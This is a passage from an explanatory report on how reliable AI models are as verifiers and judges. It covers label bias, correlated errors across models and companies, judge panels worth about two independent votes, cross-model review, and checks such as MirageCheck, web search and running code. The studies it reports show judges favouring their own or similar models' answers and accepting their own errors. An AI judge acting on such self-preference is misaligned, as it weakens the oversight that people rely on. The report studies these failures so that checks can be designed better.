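| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |

These scores show no sign that o1 was harsh on human writing. But the identical totals in labour law are partly luck, because o1 gave 0.6 points too few on one question and made up for it with extra points elsewhere. The error in civil law would matter more in practice, since it turned a narrow pass into a comfortable one. All three candidates had passed, so the comparison can't show whether o1 would fail a candidate who deserved to fail. Three scripts are also far too few to estimate a general rate of agreement.

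### What the verifier is told about the author

An auditor's prompt may name the author, or a transcript may label one speaker "agent" and another "bot". Researchers can test whether such labels change a score by attaching different ones to the same text.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the author's prose altogether by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and the description was false half the time.

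Sets labeled "own" averaged 4.9, and the same sets labeled "other" averaged 4.5. Who had really chosen the set made almost no difference. Compared with their ratings of unlabeled sets, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to "own" sets and lower scores to "other" sets. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" sets.

Both labels referred to language models, so this result doesn't show how a judge treats a person's work. The result also concerns quality, and Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether it extends to answers that someone can check. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1.

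The closest evidence on correctness comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that answers scored higher when they appeared in the assistant's turn. That position implies that the model wrote them, even without a label.

Labeling a statement as coming from a person or an LLM had very little effect on its ratings in one large experiment. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no label, "a person" and "an LLM", which produced 192,000 ratings. Three of the models agreed slightly less with statements labeled "an LLM" than with those labeled "a person", but the difference was under one percentage point. The fourth, o3-mini, gave nearly the same ratings under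 both labels.

These ratings measure agreement with opinions, not correctness. They were mostly above 90% without any label, so a label could not raise them much. Telling a model that it had written the statement itself lowered agreement in three of the four models, whereas the "own" label raised scores for most of Chae and colleagues' judges. The effect of a label evidently depends on the task.

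More specific labels can have large effects. When the label was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the label changed from "a person" to "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person would be expected to hold a different view. The label had led it to judge whether the statement suited the speaker instead of whether it was reasonable. Similarly, if an auditor's prompt described the author as a trainee, the verifier could mark down a correct answer as too advanced for one.

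Haverals and Martin found a far larger effect of labelling text as human- or machine-written. The 13 models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the passages had correct labels, and 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's version appeared to be the human one. The swap shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for 556 people. Neutral labels that didn't mention Queneau or GPT-4 had a similar effect on the models.

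The form of the task may explain much of the difference between this result and Germani and Spitale's. These models had to choose between two passages they judged about equally good, so even a slight preference could decide many of the choices. Models rating one statement at a time, with scores already near the top of the scale, had much less room to show a preference. There is also no right answer about which passage better imitates Cockney, so a judge has more reason to rely on a label than when checking a return period against a written policy.

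In that experiment, labels favoured the human author, while the studies of unlabelled products and stories found a preference for the machine. Adding a "human" label to offset the wording effect would be unwise, since there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. An auditor comparing an agent with a chatbot should leave the author out of the prompt and replace "agent" and "bot" in transcripts with the same neutral word. To test whether labels affect a particular verifier, the auditor can score a sample of replies twice with the labels swapped. Any difference must come from the labels or from random variation between runs, which the auditor can measure by scoring some replies twice with the same label.

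## Is a second model an independent check?

A shop whose chatbot runs on one company's model can have another company's model check the chatbot's answers. The value of this check depends on whether the two models get the same questions wrong. Suppose most online shops accept returns for 30 days, but this one accepts them for only 14. Both models may have learned that 30 days is usual. If neither has seen the shop's policy, the chatbot will tend to write "30 days" and the second model will tend to accept it.

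Independence is a statistical claim about mistakes. An author and a verifier are independent if, once we know the right answer to a question, their mistakes on it are unrelated. Learning that the author got the question wrong then doesn't change the chance that the verifier gets it wrong too, and learning which wrong answer the author gave doesn't help to predict the verifier's. Over a set of questions, this means that

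P(both err) = P(author errs) × P(verifier errs).

The definition is about mistakes rather than agreement in general because two good models agree most of the time by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions. When several verifiers score the same answer, their verdicts are independent if, once we know whether the answer is right, one verdict doesn't help predict another.

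A different name, company or conversation may make two models' mistakes less alike, but it doesn't make the mistakes independent. Someone has to compare them to find out whether they are.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose an author and a verifier each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 200 wrong. The verifier accepts the author's answer if it matches its own.

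Suppose an author model and a verifier model each answer 1,000 four-option questions with 80% accuracy, and the verifier accepts the author's answer when it matches its own. If their errors are independent, the verifier is right on 80% of the 800 questions the author gets right, so it accepts 640 right answers. It is also wrong on 20% of the 200 questions the author gets wrong, which is 40 questions. If wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same one on a third of those 40, so the verifier accepts about 13 wrong answers. About 2.0% of the accepted answers (13.3 / 653.3) are then wrong.

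Suppose the verifier still gets 200 questions wrong, but the author also got 100 of those wrong. On those 100, the verifier picks the author's wrong option 60% of the time, so it accepts 60 wrong answers. Its other 100 errors are on questions the author got right, so it accepts 700 of the author's right answers. Of the 760 answers it accepts, 60 (7.9%) are wrong.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
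|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 640 of 800 | 700 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Odds of being right before the check | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds of being right after acceptance | 48 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate. With independent errors, this ratio is 0.80 / 0.067, or about 12. With shared errors, it is 0.875 / 0.30, or about 2.9, so an acceptance is about four times weaker as evidence.

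Both verifiers are 80% accurate, so a developer can't tell them apart by their benchmark scores. The number of disagreements is also misleading. The verifier that shares errors with the author rejects only 240 answers, against 347 for the independent one, which might make the author look more reliable. Its rejections are right slightly more often (58% of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with 54%), but it accepts more wrong answers.

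### A new conversation or a new model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes several meanings of "independent reviewer", including a fresh conversation, a different model and uncorrelated errors. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies then reviewed them, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

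Starting a new conversation made little difference to which errors Claude found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a fresh one overlapped by 60%, about as much as repeated reviews of the same kind. Claude's fresh reviews overlapped less with those of other models, by 46% with GPT-5.4's and 37% with a small Gemini model's.

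In the first run, one fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. If their detections had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64 / 150) and found about 96 together. So the second model found errors that the first had missed, but fewer than an independent reviewer of the same ability would have.

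Two Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, far fewer than the mixed pair, but that may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is also small, and the program that matched findings to errors could credit a reviewer for flagging the right line for the wrong reason. Still, a second model is plausibly a partly independent check, which fits the earlier finding that verifiers gain most from checking answers from other model families.

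Asking the same verifier again adds less, since models tend to repeat their mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated judgements by seven open models on 250 items and found that a model's verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every setting.

### Different companies, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale, with over 350 models. They mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with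 13% by chance.

The 60% in the worked example comes from the first of these. The example also assumes that the verifier errs on half the questions the author gets wrong. That figure is invented, because Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how common those are.

More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, which consists of open models, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base design about 8, both more than the 5 points for accuracy.

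Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A developer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against its errors.

Another test used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. This happens because a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

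Suppose the judge accepts answers that match its own and is right on 80 of 100 questions, while a weaker author is right on 60. The judge errs on 4 of the questions the author gets right and 16 of the 40 the author gets wrong, and on about 10 of those 16 it gives the same wrong answer as the author. It therefore accepts 56 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, so the author's measured accuracy is about 66% instead of 60%. A stronger author who is right on 90 questions makes only 10 errors that the judge could share. If the judge errs on 7 of those 10 questions, giving the same wrong answer on 4, and on 13 of the questions the author gets right, the measured accuracy is 81% instead of 90%. The measured gap between the two authors is then about 15 points, although the real gap is 30.

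Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness between models in a way that takes their accuracy into account. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to every option, but the formula also works on plain choices. In the worked example, independent models agree on 65.3% of the questions, so the first pair scores 0. The second pair agrees on 76% and scores (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31.

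Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model that wrote the answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Some of this is deserved, since a good judge will resemble a good model more than a bad one. But when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, similarity and score were still correlated for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

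Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. If that trend continues, checks by other models will become less independent as developers rely on them more. The finding is a correlation across existing models, though, and they don't claim to have found its cause.

### Nine judges and about two votes

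If one verifier shares the author's errors, a developer might add more verifiers and go by the majority. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much a panel adds, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

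For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, consider the average of the nine judges' errors on an item. If the judges were independent, the variance of that average would be one ninth of a single judge's. With an average correlation of φ between them, it is (1 + 8φ) / 9 of a single judge's. The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance, so 1/n = (1 + 8φ) / 9, and

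n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

More judges with the same average correlation wouldn't help much, because n can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation that made the judges independent but kept each one's pattern of errors and allowed for three levels of human disagreement, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the simulation predicted fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

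Choosing judges from different companies would not have solved the problem. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, while the two pairs from the same company were each at about 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped, even though the weights came from items with known answers.

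The effective number of votes describes how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't mean that any two of the judges could replace the panel, or that the panel is as accurate as two independent judges. It describes only how the judges relate to one another, not how they relate to the author of an answer. If the author is a similar model, its answer is probably one more correlated vote.

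People's labels were less correlated than models'. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of items. This comparison favours people, because the labels that count as correct came from the same group. It also compares people only with one another. A verifier's errors may be less correlated with a human support agent's than with a chatbot's, but none of these experiments measured that.

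Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

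The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of just 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models chose correctly only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and errors that are close to random are unlikely to match anyone else's. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). A check has to be accurate as well as independent. A coin toss is independent of every author, but it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so an answer it accepts is no more likely to be right than before.

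### Judges that work differently

The judges in these panels are all language models that write text, and a different kind of system might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas ordinary language-model judges can reason before they answer. All five judged the same material, which included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

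The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items with graded ratings. The three language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would have matched. The researchers estimated this rate from how often each model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and the same human rating, which allows for general tendencies such as harshness. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

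This limits what a developer can gain by combining the two kinds of judge. In one arrangement, Jev decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The combination can be more accurate than the language model alone only if Jev keeps some cases that it gets right and the language model would get wrong, and there were few of these. With the three fast models as backup, even thresholds chosen using the correct answers gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, although the arrangement often saved a lot of money.

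Some of the shared errors may be problems with the human ratings. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases. Jev and the language models also tended to give lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the instructions the models received. If people had learned to give a 4 for work that the written scale seems to put at 3, every model that followed the scale literally would make the same apparent error.

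Shared training could be another cause. Perplexity's released training code for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a close relative of one of the language models the Decider was compared with. Jev's training data are secret. Two systems that look quite different can therefore have learned partly from the same source.

### Three verifiers with mostly different errors

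*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Each of its 2,458 test items pairs a piece of AI work with one requirement, and the verifier decides whether the work meets it. The work consists of research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and full records of coding agents' actions, which average about 49,000. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor.

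Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best verifiers, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the verifier than on how difficult a requirement is to check. A second strong verifier could therefore catch most of the first one's mistakes on such tasks.

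This result is much more encouraging than Kohli's or Hossain and colleagues', but part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. The table applies five measures to the two cases in the worked example.

| Measure | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the author's errors on which the verifier also errs | 20% | 50% |
| Overlap (errors in common, out of all errors by either) | 11% | 33% |
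| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.38 |
| Same wrong option when both err | 33% | 60% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.31 |

In this example, even a 33% overlap comes with nearly four times as many wrong answers among the accepted ones. The overlap expected by chance depends on how often the models err. It is 11% for two independent models that each err 20% of the time, but under 3% if each errs 5% of the time.

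We can use this for a rough comparison, assuming that Peng and colleagues' overlap is the measure in the table. The three verifiers' balanced accuracies, which weight met and unmet requirements equally, were 91% to 95% on the research reports and 85% to 89% on the coding records. If those were their ordinary accuracies and their errors were independent, the average overlap would be about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The reported overlaps are about four times as high on the reports and three times as high on the coding records, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.22 and 0.24. Kohli's correlation was 0.39 and Hossain and colleagues' was 0.56, so these verifiers' errors were less alike than those in the other experiments, but they weren't independent.

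The task could account for some of the remaining difference. Peng and colleagues' verifiers had the evidence in front of them, though it was sometimes buried in a long record. If one verifier overlooks a line in 49,000 tokens, another may well catch it. In a separate test, taking a majority vote over several attempts by the same model improved accuracy, especially on the coding records, which suggests that some of the errors were oversights of this kind. Repeated attempts are much less useful when two models lack a fact or have learned the same false claim.

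The verifiers also differed in strictness. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict verifiers err mainly by rejecting work that meets the requirement and lenient ones by accepting work that doesn't. These two kinds of error can't occur on the same item, so differences in strictness lower the overall overlap. But two lenient verifiers could still accept much of the same bad work. An auditor needs the overlap among wrong answers alone, because an average over all items doesn't provide it.

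### When the answer key is the problem

Ambiguous or wrong labels can make independent judges look as if they share errors. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. Two groups of people then labelled every item separately, and the researchers resolved the groups' disagreements. Kohli, by contrast, used 1,000 sentence pairs, and at least 80% of people chose the same label for only 179 of them. On those clearer pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes, compared with 2.18 on the full set. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39. Ambiguity thus seems to explain some of the correlation in Kohli's panel, but not most of it.

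Wrong labels inflate the apparent correlation between judges' errors most when the judges are accurate. Suppose two judges each make real errors on 5% of 1,000 items, independently, and 4% of the labels are wrong. On the 40 items with wrong labels, both judges are usually right and so get marked wrong. Each judge appears to err on 86 items, and they appear to err together on about 38. If their apparent errors were independent, they would overlap on about 7. The apparent correlation is 0.40, even though their real errors are unrelated. If the judges really erred on 35% of the items, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of less than 0.02.

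Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly reversing between 1% and 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this result for their ten small-model judges, which were right only about 63% of the time, so it offers little reassurance about GPT, Claude and Grok. Those three appeared to err on only about 8% of the pairs, so a few wrong labels could account for much of their 0.56 correlation, though there's no direct evidence that they do.

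*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer tests had inherited mistakes from older ones, including faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro, the source of Goel and colleagues' questions. It also found items with duplicate options or no single best answer. As models improve and make fewer real errors, bad items account for a larger share of the errors that remain, which may partly explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes.

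Question difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each err on 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, the second model errs on 31% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 20% of all questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed earlier findings of correlated errors with a baseline that allows for difficulty. The correlations became much weaker, and some reversed.

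Other researchers found that difficulty mattered less, but their results depend on how they measured difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlation between leading models stayed almost unchanged on one set of pairs and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. They judged difficulty by how small models performed, and the pairs that small models get wrong aren't necessarily the ones Claude gets wrong. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not match what is hard for models either.

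An auditor who only wants to know how many wrong answers got through doesn't need to know why the verifier accepted them, as long as they really are wrong. If the verifier accepts 60 of the author's 200 errors, those 60 errors reach customers whether the models learned from the same web pages or the questions were hard. The cause does matter when deciding what to do next. A model with different training may catch an error that comes from a shared false belief. But if both models are wrong because neither has the shop's returns policy, a third model without the policy will probably be wrong too.

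## What makes a second check add new evidence?

A second check adds evidence if it separates right from wrong among the answers that the first check accepted. In the shop manager's sample, the verifier accepted 56 correct replies and 14 wrong ones at a threshold of 0.8. If a second check accepts all 70, it adds nothing. If it accepts 50 of the correct replies and 7 of the wrong ones, the share of accepted replies that are correct rises from 80% to 88%. The second check has to reject the wrong replies among those 70 at a higher rate than the correct ones, but it doesn't need to be very accurate overall.

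### Starting a new conversation

When a model reviews its work in the same conversation it wrote it in, the input still contains the instructions, the earlier drafts and the reasons for each choice. These may steer the model towards approving the result. The simplest remedy is to paste the finished work into a new conversation.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Claude's reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and those in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for a second review in the original conversation gave a clearly worse score of 21.7%.

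The first version of the paper reported that reviewing work in a new conversation beat a single ordinary self-review, based on the first of three runs. Song later excluded one run of self-reviews whose records looked unreliable, and the advantage was no longer significant in the remaining data. The reviewer in the new conversation also saw only the work, not the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

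An auditor who scores an outside answer has usually started a new conversation anyway, so there is little left to gain from this remedy.

### Bringing in a different model

Song then reused the same pieces and the same Claude reviews to test outside reviewers. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model.

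Those figures come from the first run, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with only 37 and 29 in the next two. Mixed pairs still found more errors than Claude pairs across all combinations of runs (44.7% to 56.7%, versus 30.0% to 42.7%), though every run used the same 30 pieces. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer in the first run raised the total only to 58.0%.

Two details of the set-up could have favored GPT-5.4. It ran inside a coding tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, though none of its findings mentions them. The second detail is language. The pieces were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The program matched findings to errors by looking for words they shared with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have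 failed to credit some of Claude's correct findings.

Another problem is that Claude's reviews survive only as files transcribed by the session that ran the experiment, without the original output. In the excluded run, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. The 56.7% and 42.7% figures don't depend on that run, but nobody can check the other Claude reviews against original output either. Song also left out 14 failed reviews by outside models, which the first analysis had counted as finding nothing. He discloses all of this, along with a test on public data from an older benchmark in which mixing models made no detectable difference.

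A different model also makes its own mistakes. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

### Solving the problem again

If the verifier writes its own answer without seeing the proposed one, the proposed answer can't influence it. *Verification Mirage* tested how much this helps when a model checks its own answers about medical images.

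The VeriMap audit covered six small open models and five sets of questions about scans and other medical images. Each model answered the questions and then, in a new conversation, judged whether each answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy implies that they accepted about 81% of the right ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15.

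The researchers also had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, without naming the author, giving 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each author's errors were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. For a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own. A general preference for their own answers doesn't fully explain this, because in a smaller test the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

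The models leaned towards whatever answer they were shown. One test used questions where Phi-4 had accepted a proposed answer but gave a different one when it solved the problem again. When the researchers proposed the second answer instead, Phi-4 often accepted that too. It accepted both "yes" and "no" to the same question in 63 of 68 cases.

Hiding a model's earlier wrong answer removed that problem but left a worse one, because when the model solved the question again, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, and only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Most of the remaining answers were new errors.

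For some questions, the researchers gave the models better access to the image by marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it. These changes didn't measurably improve the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones either.

These were small models checking their own answers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often a leading model would miss another company's errors. But the results do show that a verifier can re-solve a problem without seeing the original answer and still make the same mistake.

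### A test the answer could fail

MirageCheck prompts the model for a specific observation that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted.

Suppose a model is asked whether a nodule lies in the left or right half of an image. It wrongly answers "left half" and accepts that answer. MirageCheck then proceeds as follows.

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question without seeing its first answer. This time it writes "right half".
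2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "How far across the image is the centre of the nodule?"
3. In another new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It replies, "About 70% of the way from the left edge."
4. The model sees that observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks "right half" as the better match. This isn't the original answer, so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

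The second answer only helps determine what to measure and doesn't count against the first. If the nodule had been 30% of the way across, the original answer would have stood.

A separate experiment tested whether the measurement has to be relevant to the question. Five models judged answers about the position of a marked region in 40 scans. With no added information, they gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. When the question was about left and right, telling them how far across the image the region lay raised this to 57%. Telling them how far down it lay, which was true but irrelevant, gave 44%. Relevance therefore mattered, but even with a measurement that settled the question, the models gave a wrong verdict or no readable verdict in 43% of attempts.

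The table shows MirageCheck's results on PMC-VQA, one of the five question sets. The last column shows how much an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 72.5% | 85.2% | × 1.18 |
| Withdraw acceptance if a new answer disagrees | 64.9% | 81.3% | × 1.25 |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 68.6% | × 1.70 |

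MirageCheck did add evidence, because it withdrew 44% of the mistaken acceptances but only 19% of the deserved ones. However, it also raised the share of right answers rejected from 14.8% to 31.4%, and it took about nine model calls per answer where the researchers recorded the count. If half of the answers are right to begin with, an answer accepted after the check still has only a 63% chance of being right.

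The size of the overall gain is unclear. The abstract reports that MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the strongest method that forms its view before seeing the answer. The averages by model match this figure (59.4% to 44.8%), but the averages by question set show a drop of 19.4 points (58.9% to 39.5%). Both should cover the same 30 combinations of model and question set, so at least one of the tables must contain an error. On MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected so many correct ones that its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than that of an ordinary verdict.

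The researchers also fed the verdicts back to the models as advice over five rounds of correction. With ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

A test of this kind can also fail if the model misreads the result, because every step still relies on one model's knowledge. In the earlier brain scan example, leading models placed a lesion on the patient's right because it appeared on the right of the image. MirageCheck might correctly locate the lesion in the right half of the image, but a model that doesn't account for how radiologists view scans would then match this to "right" and confirm the mistake.

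### Looking the answer up

Documents can supply facts that neither the author nor the verifier has. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four small models judge other models' answers to factual questions, first from memory and then with the top three results of a web search for the question. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on answers by Qwen3-8B. PopQA contains many questions about obscure subjects.

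| Judge | TriviaQA, memory | TriviaQA, search | PopQA, memory | PopQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68 | 79 | 47 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 84 | 44 | 88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78 | 86 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 82 | 68 | 88 |

Search improved accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points in all 32 combinations of author, judge and question set. In one case, Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The larger Qwen3-14B, working from memory, accepted this as a well-documented fact. It rejected the answer after a search returned Johnny Depp's name instead.

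The documents may not explain all of the improvement, though. In another test, Badshah and colleagues let the judge abstain when unsure and measured the share of answers it could decide while keeping errors among its verdicts below 20%. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B could decide 5% from memory. Asking it whether its own verdict was correct raised this to only 7%, while adding search raised it to 74%. They attribute the gain to the evidence, but the figure was still 57% when they used the search prompt with no search results in it. With nothing to support an answer, the judge may have rejected more of them, which would often be right if many of the answers were wrong.

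Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also found that a tool's benefit depends on the prompt it is compared with. GPT-4o chose between two long factual responses, one of which contained inserted errors. With a simple prompt, it chose correctly 63% of the time, and a tool that checked each claim on the web raised this to 81%. With a longer prompt that also had it write its own response first, it chose correctly 78% of the time, and the tool raised this to only 80%.

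Search should help most when the model hasn't learned the answer in training. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), giving a small model documents raised its score on PopQA from 63 to 78 out of 100, but made almost no difference on a set of statements about cities, where it scored 96 without them. On the misinformation claims in *CommunityFact* (2026), every model with web access did better than every model without it. But in *CaseFacts* (2026), which covers claims about US Supreme Court decisions, open web search left the verdicts about as accurate as before and made the cited evidence worse.

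A document can show what a source says, but someone still has to judge whether the source is reliable, current and about the same thing as the question. One of Badshah and colleagues' questions is which North African country's flag is just green, and the answer key lists Libya. The first search result describes the plain green flag of Muammar Gaddafi's government, a flag that Libya replaced in 2011. The search correctly led the judge to reject "Chad", but it could just as easily have led it to accept an answer that is years out of date. Similarly, the shop's returns page might be an old version or exclude opened headphones.

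### Running the code

A verifier can run a computer program instead of reading it. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) compared the two methods on 421 programming problems. Two specially trained versions of a small Qwen model had, for unknown reasons, begun to produce code that Python couldn't parse, usually because of a stray closing bracket. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers by reading them alongside a reference solution. For one of the two versions, it accepted 83% of the answers with valid syntax and 61% of those without. More than half of the answers it approved could not run.

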